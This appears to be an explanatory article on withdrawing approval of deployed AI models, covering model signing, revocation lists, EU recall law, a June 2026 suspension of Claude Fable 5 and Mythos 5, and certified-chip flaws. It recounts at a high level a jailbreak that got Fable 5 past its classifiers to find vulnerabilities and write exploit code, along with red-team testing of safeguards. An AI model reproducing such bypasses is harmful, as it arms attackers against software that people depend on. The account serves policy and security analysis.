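# Revoking approval for deployed AI models after exploitable flaws are found

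## What it means to approve an AI model and to take the approval back

Revoking approval for a deployed AI model means withdrawing permission to release or use it, usually because someone has found a flaw that the original tests missed. The approval may be a company's own decision to release the model, a government clearance, a certificate or a digital signature on a file. Makers of software, chips and consumer products have long had to withdraw such approvals. Makers of AI models have less experience with this. One prominent case is the forced suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026.

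### The model and what surrounds it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and offer a hosted model, which runs on their own or a cloud company's computers and which customers use over the internet. Others release an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. People often train a downloaded model further or compress it, which produces a derivative model with different weights.

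The recitals of the European Union's AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, mention that models can be supplied through a programming interface, by direct download or as a physical copy. They treat a model as a component that becomes an "AI system" once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. This distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, laws like the AI Act try to give model providers and system providers different duties. The paper also finds that older definitions fit today's large language models poorly.

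What a customer uses is nearly always a system in this sense, and some of its parts exist only for safety. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, lists the protections it plans to keep around models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. They include safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests or dangerous answers. Access controls let some trusted users past those classifiers. Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. (A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden tasks.)

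A flaw can lie in any of these parts, and its location affects what has to change. If a classifier misses some kind of dangerous request, the weights are unchanged since approval, and a better classifier may be enough. If the wrong person is added to the list of trusted users, the access rules are at fault and everything else may be working as designed. A dangerous habit that the model learned in training is harder to deal with, since the developer may have to retrain the model or stop offering it. Someone who runs downloaded weights doesn't have the developer's classifiers or access rules, so an approval that depended on them is little evidence that their own copy is safe.

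### Who approves a model, and what exactly they approve

In most cases, the developer decides whether to approve a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether deployment plans that depend on it can go ahead. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models already posing similar risks, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment. These assessments appear every three to six months and cover all the company's publicly deployed models, with extra analyses for significantly more capable ones. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for a model, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In May, OpenAI (2026) described that framework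 as still the foundation of its approach. At both companies, the approval covers a model together with a set of safeguards, so a model whose classifier has stopped working is, strictly, no longer what the executives approved.

Governments also test models before release, but it is doubtful whether the result counts as an approval. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability, so the designation marks a model as powerful rather than safe. The order also bars reading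 the section on this framework as authority for a compulsory licence or preclearance, so strictly speaking there is no permit to revoke.

The White House finalized its framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had still not published it on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. So the public cannot tell whether the framework contains any procedure for reversing a favourable result. The US standards agency NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release, but these provided for no public transparency about the testing and left out other leading developers, according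 to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Voluntary access can also end. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, would not get to test new models from either company.

A conformity certificate, which the AI Act provides for in the case of systems it classes as high-risk, is closer to what most people imagine by approval. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the Act's list of definitions, defines a conformity assessment as the process of showing whether such a system meets the Act's requirements. An outside assessor, if there is one, is called a "notified body" and may test, certify and inspect. The provider applies the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. The assessment, certificate and marking all apply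 to a particular system and the purpose the provider intends for it. A "substantial modification" is a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the purpose. A newly discovered flaw does not fit that definition, because the system itself has not changed.

The last kind of approval is a digital signature, which attaches to particular files. Usually the publisher signs, although other organizations can add signed statements of their own. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three claims that a signature can carry. An integrity claim is that these are the files the signer meant to release. A provenance claim describes how the signer made the model and from what. A property claim can be almost anything else, such as a score on a named test. The guidance states that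 signing alone guarantees nothing about a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Since March 2025, the chip company NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue. A hospital that checks such a signature learns that the file is NVIDIA's, but not whether the model is hard to attack, unless the signer has added a claim about that.

Signing makes most sense for models that people download. Meiklejohn et al. (2025) argue in *Position* that publishers of open models should sign them because attackers can otherwise swap a model for something malicious. They note that some of the risks they describe have already led to real attacks.

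### A signature that outlives the decision behind it

In an invented example, a testing laboratory examines a model that summarizes patients' notes and decides that hospitals may use it. The laboratory then signs the model using the method described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). A program computes a hash of every file in the model, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs a list of these hashes with the laboratory's signing key, which only the laboratory holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to forge one. A certificate, which is also a signed statement, links the public key to the laboratory's name.

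A hospital downloads the model. Its server is the relying party, meaning the person, program or device that checks an approval before using something. The server first confirms that the hospital accepts this signer. It then verifies the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the signed list. Everything matches, so the server loads the model. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends running this check right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory.

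Six weeks later the laboratory learns that outsiders can manipulate the summaries, and it no longer approves of the model. The signature check at the hospital still succeeds because neither the files nor the signature has changed. The signature shows that the laboratory approved the model when it signed, but checking it can't reveal that the laboratory has since changed its mind. The laboratory has to publish its decision somewhere, and the server has to check there.

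The laboratory could use a revocation list, a published list of certificates that should no longer be trusted even though they have not expired. But if the laboratory signs everything under one certificate, the server will reject its sound models along with the bad one. A blocklist is more precise. It lists specific items that a device must refuse to run, identified here by their hashes, and allows everything else. With an allowlist, the server runs only what is on the list, and the laboratory withdraws approval by removing the model. The choice matters most for files that nobody has assessed. If a technician at the hospital has trained the model a little further, the new version has different hashes. A server with a blocklist will run it despite the flaw, whereas a server with an allowlist will refuse.

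None of these lists helps a server that cannot get the current version. The server must either fail open, running the model as if the approval still held, or fail closed, refusing to run it until it can check. In a hospital, failing open gives an attacker a reason to cut the connection, but if the server fails closed, an ordinary network fault can leave doctors without the tool.

The Coalition for Secure AI's guidance explains in detail how to make and check signatures, but it does not set out a revocation list. Its remedy for a false claim is that the consumer can place less trust in whoever signed it. A signer who uses ordinary certificates could use the revocation lists that come with them, but those lists withdraw trust from a key. The laboratory in the example still has good reason to trust its key and no longer approves of just one model.

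### Patch, suspension, withdrawal, recall

The laboratory and the model's developer can respond to a flaw in several ways, which news coverage tends to confuse. A patch repairs the flaw while the product stays in use. Patching a hosted model can be quick, because the provider changes the classifier or the weights on its own machines and every customer gets the new version at once. For a downloaded model, a patch is a new set of files with a new signature, and the signature on the old files stays valid until someone revokes it. A suspension is a temporary stop while people examine or fix the flaw.

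EU product law defines withdrawal and recall, and the AI Act adapts those definitions. Withdrawal is any measure to stop an AI system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Recall applies to systems that customers already have, and covers any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or make it unusable. Both definitions are the same in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which shows the 2026 amendments. Outside EU law, people use "withdrawing approval" loosely for both kinds of measure.

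Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a provider of a general-purpose model to "withdraw or recall the model". The definitions for systems work well enough for a hosted model. Every use depends on the provider's computers, so cutting off supply also disables use, and withdrawal and recall are nearly the same. The two differ for downloaded weights. A provider can withdraw the file by taking it off its website in minutes, but "returning" a file that thousands of people have copied means very little, and the provider usually has no way to disable it remotely. It is also unclear how far a recall would extend to products that other companies have built on the model.

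The definition of recall is also limited to systems "made available to deployers", and the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A measure aimed at professional users might still reach private users in practice, but the wording does not clearly require this.

### Six steps, any of which can fail

A withdrawal, whatever its legal label, must go through the same steps before a flawed copy goes out of use. In the hospital's case, the steps are as follows.

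1. Someone discovers the flaw and gets word to the laboratory. If the finder keeps quiet, or writes to an address that nobody reads, the approval stands.
2. The laboratory judges the flaw. It may wrongly conclude that the problem is minor, or that it lies in another company's software.
3. Someone with the authority to do so orders the withdrawal. A laboratory that is certain about the flaw but has no procedure for reversing its own decision can get stuck here.
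4. The laboratory tells the relying parties, for instance by adding the model's hashes to a blocklist. Servers that never fetch the list hear nothing.
5. The relying parties obey. The hospital's server may have the new blocklist and consult it only when it loads a model. If the flawed model has been in memory since spring, it will go on summarizing notes until someone restarts the server.
6. Someone confirms the result, by asking the servers what they are running or by testing whether they still accept the model.

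If any one of the first five steps fails, the copy stays trusted. Skipping the sixth does no harm if the first five worked, but without it nobody knows whether they did.

Losses also add up from step to step. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the model, the notice reaches 90% of them, and 90% of those act on it. Then 810 hospitals stop using the model and 190 continue, even though each step looked fairly successful to the people in charge of it. A hosted model has far fewer points of failure, because only the provider and perhaps a few cloud companies have to carry out the fourth and fifth steps.

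The exposure window is the time from the discovery of a flaw until the last relying party stops trusting the model. If a laboratory needs three days to judge the flaw and publish the order, and a hospital's server fetches its blocklist once a week, the window may last up to ten days even if everyone does their job. A server that nobody restarts can keep the window open for months.

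## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take its two newest models offline, three days after their release, because another company had reported a jailbreak. The government had never used export controls to stop the use of a commercial AI model already available to the public. The models stayed offline for about two and a half weeks. Anthropic and the government still disagree about whether the flaw was serious enough to justify the suspension.

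### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published the day the controls ended. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organizations through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), offered Fable 5 from launch, Gerstenhaber (2026) announced it for Google Cloud the same day, and Microsoft sold it through its Foundry service.

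Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the new model's safeguards while testing it, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. It is unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites an unnamed source who claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. At least five other companies called officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

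Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, one of them told Axios. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. That deadline, which many news stories mention, passed at 2:30 pm with the models still up.

Anthropic received the formal order at 5:21 pm, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening. The order was an "is-informed letter" from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, a kind of export-control directive that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes as company-specific. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States,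 use either model. Both models were offline by about 10 pm.

### Why an order about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Under the government's "deemed export" standard, giving a controlled model to a foreign national counts as exporting it, even if that person is in the United States. Lutnick's letter therefore also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, though it did not forbid Americans to use the models.

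To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship. It had no reliable way to check, and the order took effect immediately. An internet address or payment card gives some idea of where a customer is, but neither establishes citizenship. Anthropic also knows very little about people who use its models through other companies' products. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for all customers.

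Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary critical of the order, argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that Anthropic had no other way to comply. The phone call at 1 pm supports this reading, since the caller reportedly asked for both models to be taken down. The Miami Herald pointed out that export controls typically block future sales to particular buyers, whereas this one affected a product that ordinary customers were already using, so it looked more like a recall.

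### How serious the bypass was

Both sides broadly agree that researchers in Amazon's tests got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. They disagree about how much this would help an attacker.

Officials regarded the report as strong evidence. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that it came from a "highly credible" partner whom both the government and Anthropic trusted. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, citing Politico, reports that officials felt they had "proof" and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not change their minds. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the most alarming public description of the flaw, reporting that Amazon and five other companies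 had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic denies that the reported bypass did this, and the government has not published evidence that would settle the matter.

A group linked to China was also suspected of having already used the bypass. Nolan traces this suspicion to unnamed sources quoted by the news site Semafor, which could not establish what evidence the government had. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company.

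Anthropic first defended itself by pointing to the testing it had arranged before release. The company, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrower bypasses were likely to turn up. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 as showing that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer, multi-step work within days. This is compatible with Anthropic's account if the institute's jailbreak fell short of universal, but it suggests that a capable team could get past some of the safeguards fairly quickly.

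Anthropic's second defence was that Amazon's bypass worked only on requests within what the company calls a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its safety classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that the model answers only those that look clearly safe, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its account, Fable 5 did some routine defensive work that the classifiers would normally have blocked as a precaution, but never revealed the abilities that made Mythos-class models worrying.

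The best evidence for this is a comparison that Anthropic ran after the shutdown. It tried to reproduce Amazon's findings with weaker models, and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, among others, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the code demonstrating an attack. If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline kept nothing in Amazon's report from attackers, because they could have got it from other models.

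The comparison covers only the results that Amazon's researchers wrote down, and someone with more time and worse intentions might have taken the same bypass further. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but reproducing a handful of results can't show how far a bypass could go.

One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, read the report after receiving it privately from Anthropic. She runs the company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order "misguided" and said the model had only done what people defending software need it to do. She also predicted that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, but Moussouris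 said her colleagues had not yet read the report. Their support is evidence of how much they valued the models, but it is little evidence about this particular flaw.

Two weeks into the shutdown, CNAS still described the exact severity of the bypass as contested. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026). He did not explain how the evaluators had rated the bypass.

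The two sides may have disagreed partly because they were addressing different questions. Anthropic repeatedly discussed the bypass and how little it yielded. In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, a danger that has more to do with how powerful the models are. The restriction on Mythos 5 fits this reading. AWS describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 without the safety classifiers, so a way around those classifiers is little reason to restrict it. Concern about who might obtain the underlying model would explain both restrictions.

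### Whether Anthropic refused to act

The government's second complaint was about Anthropic's behaviour. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after he refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic's initial position was that the issue was not real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything, received no details in the first call, and was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

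These accounts are closer than they sound. Anthropic argued on Friday that the bypass was minor, and it did not take the models down when the government first asked. It may still have been willing to work on a fix, but an official who wanted the model taken down that afternoon might reasonably have understood the argument as a refusal. Anthropic had little time in any case, since at most three days passed between the model's release and the letter.

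It is unclear whether officials asked Anthropic before June 9 to delay the models. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, reported an official's claim that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause their release, which suggests an earlier request. But Axios' fuller story the next day placed the unsuccessful talks early on Friday, June 12, when Fable 5 was already public.

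Anthropic says it did have the government's explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Another source close to the company said only that Anthropic notified the government several times and the government did not object. The difference matters because it determines what the government took back on June 12. President Trump's executive order on testing advanced models, issued ten days earlier, did not create a mandatory permit, so any approval was probably informal. The Decoder adds that officials faulted Anthropic for releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse the order called for, which could have approved the release.

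Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. Earlier in the year the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, though Sacks denied any connection with the June order. Anthropic had also added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of Mythos users, and officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have affected the timing of the order more than the decision to issue it.

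### The terms of return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had reached an impasse. One difficulty was that officials had given several conditions for ending the suspension. Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks and which no patch could speed up. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and many security experts doubt that any company can build those. Fable 5 was still suspended on the evening of June 18, when Herrera and Nolan were still describing its return as a mystery, although some websites state that it came back that day with nationality checks.

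Mythos 5 came back first. In a letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release it to "certain trusted partners", but the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were eligible for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned sooner because the government could go through a list of named American organizations. The government could not do this for the general public, so Fable 5 had to wait for better safeguards.

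On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was back on Anthropic's own services worldwide on July 1. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, based on a letter from Lutnick, that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not meet these commitments.

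The technical change was a new safety classifier, which Anthropic trained while working with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic published no figures from those tests. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist others.

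The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted a similar problem when she wrote that any fix would weaken the model for defenders, but she was too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these false alarms.

Besides the classifier, Anthropic publicly promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with its own staff helping the government's testers. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint research, and agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Separately, it began drafting a common scale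 for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

The cloud companies had to restore service separately, and on June 30 Anthropic said only that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry would do so as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), a hands-on test dated July 1, found the model working again on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Amazon has also confirmed the model's return. Google Cloud's documentation lists Fable 5 as generally available but does not give the date it came back, and the date for Microsoft Foundry is also unclear.

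### What customers lost

Fable 5 stopped working on a Friday night with almost no warning to customers, and anyone using it for a long task had to finish the work some other way. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could switch to a weaker one, such as Opus 4.8. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that figure does not measure how many had come to depend on it in three days.

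Concrete accounts of harm are scarce. Nolan quotes Al Carns, a British member of parliament, as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. But Carns's point was about lost technological leadership, and Nolan gives no example of a hospital that had to stop something important. Security teams probably lost more. Organizations in Project Glasswing had been using Mythos models to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers did, and those outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 returned. The law firm Steptoe quotes an open letter in which security leaders complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

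The bigger shock for many foreign users was that the models could be suspended at all. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Steptoe warned that a government order could deprive a lawyer's practice of an AI tool overnight, and that this problem might outlast the suspension. The effects also reached other developers' customers. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners.

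Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, told users of Vercel, which resells access to AI models, that the Fable 5 they could use again from July 1 was the same model as before but that its classifiers had changed. Zheng warned that ordinary coding might trigger them for a while and suggested setting up another model to take over when that happened. A program that had worked on June 12 could therefore behave differently in July even if its owner had not changed it.

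### A switch that only hosted models have

The shutdown was easy to carry out. Access ended less than five hours after the letter because a few companies controlled all the computers that ran the models. Even if Amazon's researchers found the bypass on the day of release, the exposure lasted less than four days. The argument between the government and Anthropic over whether to act took place only on the last day.

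If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the same letter would not have disabled copies that people had already downloaded. Moussouris raised a related objection at the time, writing that export controls could not reach foreign and open-weight systems, many of which she expected to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. The June suspension does not show how many people would delete or replace a downloaded model if a government told them to, because no customer had to make that choice.

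## Why an approved product can still be insecure

Attackers can find a way to exploit a product even if its approval was correct when it was granted. This usually happens because the testers did not look where the flaw was, the product or its settings changed after the test, or attackers later developed new methods. These causes can overlap, and it is often hard to tell afterwards which one caused the problem. Certified security chips have the longest record, and there is also good data on medical devices that use AI. The evidence on AI models is newer, but official testers have repeatedly got past the models' safeguards within hours.

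### Flaws that the test did not cover

Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of chips, smartcards, operating systems and other products. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) explains that the vendor writes a Security Target, which defines the scope of the evaluation and the requirements the product must meet. A testing laboratory then checks the product against that document and looks for vulnerabilities. A vendor can therefore keep a weak part out of the evaluation by defining the scope narrowly.

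*sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023), a large study of these certificates, gives the example of a network camera. Its evaluation assumed that attackers could never connect a malicious device to the camera's local network, so the laboratory probably did not test the network interface. The certificate may still be accurate, since the camera may meet every requirement in its Security Target. But a buyer worried about attacks over the network learns almost nothing from it. An earlier critic made the same complaint about a certified version of Windows, whose evaluation assumed that users were well managed and not hostile.

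### Changes after the test

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one configuration of a product. Vendors can get minor changes approved through "maintenance updates" without repeating the whole evaluation. However, customers and manufacturers use certified parts in ways the evaluators did not examine.

Estonia's identity cards had a problem of this kind. The chips are meant to generate secret keys internally so that nobody else ever has a copy. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that more than 70,000 cards had keys generated outside the chip and then transferred onto it, apparently to avoid long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. Even a secure chip could not protect a key before it was transferred.

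Another smartcard contained a certified cryptographic component with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. The component's documentation stated that the fast functions lacked certain protections. According to the researchers who discovered the resulting flaw, the card's developers probably used the fast functions by mistake. The card then received its own certificate.

AI models change more often than smartcards. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI published new jailbreak tests alongside an update to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it had released earlier that summer. Repeating the tests is good practice because the earlier results were for a version that ChatGPT users were no longer getting.

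### Attacks that improve while the product stays the same

By January 2026, testers had found no universal jailbreak against a set of Anthropic's defences in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, according to CNAS. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful way of finding jailbreaks, which works even when attackers cannot see a model's weights. A test result from January is weaker evidence of security after February, even if the developer has changed nothing, because the testers did not have the new method.

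Security approvals differ from many other approvals, such as bridge inspections, because attackers can study the product and develop better techniques after approval. A security evaluator can test only against known attacks and any new ones the laboratory can devise in the time available, so the result becomes less informative as attackers learn.

### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

In 2017 researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers in the field. The flaw was in a software library that generated keys on the chips, and it let attackers recover the secret keys the chips were supposed to protect.

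The affected products had Common Criteria certificates. Janovsky and colleagues link the flawed version of the library to two German chip certificates from 2012, and Estonia's identity cards relied on a French certificate from 2013. The flaw therefore went unnoticed for about five years, and possibly longer. The German certificates explicitly covered the library, so the evaluation was broad enough to include the flaw, but the tests still missed it.

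Estonians use their identity cards for banking, medical prescriptions, voting and proving who they are in person. On August 30, 2017, researchers told RIA, the state authority responsible for the system, about the flaw. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) put the number of affected cards at about 800,000, belonging to more than half the population. According to the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna, the view in Estonia at first was that a theoretical risk did not justify revoking the certificates of every affected card, and that the state would have to revoke them only if someone cracked a real card.

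The government held that position for about two months. In early November it blocked the certificates of 760,000 cards, after researchers found that the flaw was more dangerous than they had first reported. SC Media noted that people could still use a blocked card as a physical identity document. A software update let many cardholders renew their certificates without getting a new card, and some could do it from home. A month later, about 330,000 cards had been updated, less than half of those blocked.

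Estonia suspended the digital certificates that tie the keys on a card to its holder. These are separate from the chips' Common Criteria certificates. It is unclear what happened to the Common Criteria certificates, partly because public records do not distinguish certificates that were withdrawn from those that expired as planned. Janovsky and colleagues found this problem when they looked at certificates that had lasted less than a year.

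### EUCLEAK

When ROCA became public, Infineon's chips already contained another serious flaw, which went unreported until 2024. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) demonstrated it on a YubiKey 5, a small device people plug into a computer to prove their identity when signing in. An attacker who had the device for a few minutes could obtain enough information to extract its secret key later and make a working copy.

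Roche estimates that the flaw had existed for more than 14 years and had passed through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. According to a passage from the paper that a reader quoted on Schneier on Security (2024), these evaluations took place from 2010 to 2024, and there were also nearly 30 certificate maintenances. Each evaluation was at one of the two highest of the five levels of vulnerability testing.

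It is unclear how many units had the flaw. The flaw affects every YubiKey 5 with firmware older than version 5.7, and Roche believes it affects all Infineon security chips that run the same cryptographic library. Such chips are also in electronic passports, cryptocurrency wallets and cars, but Roche had not checked whether the attack works on those products. SC Media reports that disclosure to the companies began in April 2024 and that Infineon confirmed in July that it had tested a patch. It is also unclear whether any certification body withdrew a certificate because of EUCLEAK.

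Better attack methods partly explain why Roche found a flaw that about 80 evaluations had missed. As far as Roche knows, nobody had previously shown that this type of calculation could leak secrets in this way. But the evaluators had confidential documents from the manufacturer, whereas Roche had to reconstruct the design from outside. Some of the evaluations also took place after ROCA had given everyone a reason to examine Infineon's library more closely. Evaluators who repeat a predecessor's tests on nearly the same code are likely to repeat its mistakes, so 80 evaluations provide much less assurance than 80 independent attempts would.

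The attack requires physical access, expensive equipment and technical skill. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how another security firm, NCC Group, took on a request to reproduce it. Roche advised people to keep using their YubiKeys, because signing in without one would leave them more exposed to phishing, which is far more common.

### How often certified products turn out to be flawed

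ROCA and EUCLEAK are famous because they were so serious, and they don't show how common such failures are. Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure this by writing software that downloads the public records of every Common Criteria certificate and extracts each product's maker, name and version. The software then looks for matching products in the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of known security flaws. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of the proposed matches to be correct.

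Of 5,356 certificates (1,631 still active), 362, or about 7%, had at least one known vulnerability. The true share is probably higher because many flaws never reach the database. Smartcard makers rarely use it, and the researchers found only two distinct smartcard flaws there, one of them ROCA, so they left smartcards out of most of their analysis. In the other products, the most common kinds of flaw were much the same as in ordinary open-source software.

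About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public only after the product was certified. The other 41% were already public, though some of those products may have included a patch that isn't recorded in the public documents.

The study also suggests that certification bodies seldom react visibly to new flaws. Only two of the 43 certificates that lasted less than a year had a known vulnerability, so the researchers suspect that most early endings have other causes. They also read 25 maintenance updates for products with flaws found after certification. One update left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the guidance so that the feature would stay switched off. Another fixed three flaws that were already public when the product was first certified three years earlier. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the scope of the evaluation, but gave their reasons only in a confidential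 report.

The software also collects certificates issued under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic products, but the 2023 analysis does not cover them. Janovsky and colleagues cite earlier research by Cohney and colleagues, who read FIPS 140 documents by hand and found products with critically flawed random-number generators. Attackers could presumably have found these products the same way, since the documents were public.

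### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

Medical devices offer a closer comparison with AI models, because some of them contain AI and US regulators publish their recalls. Nearly all AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which does not require tests on patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the government's recall records and found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once.

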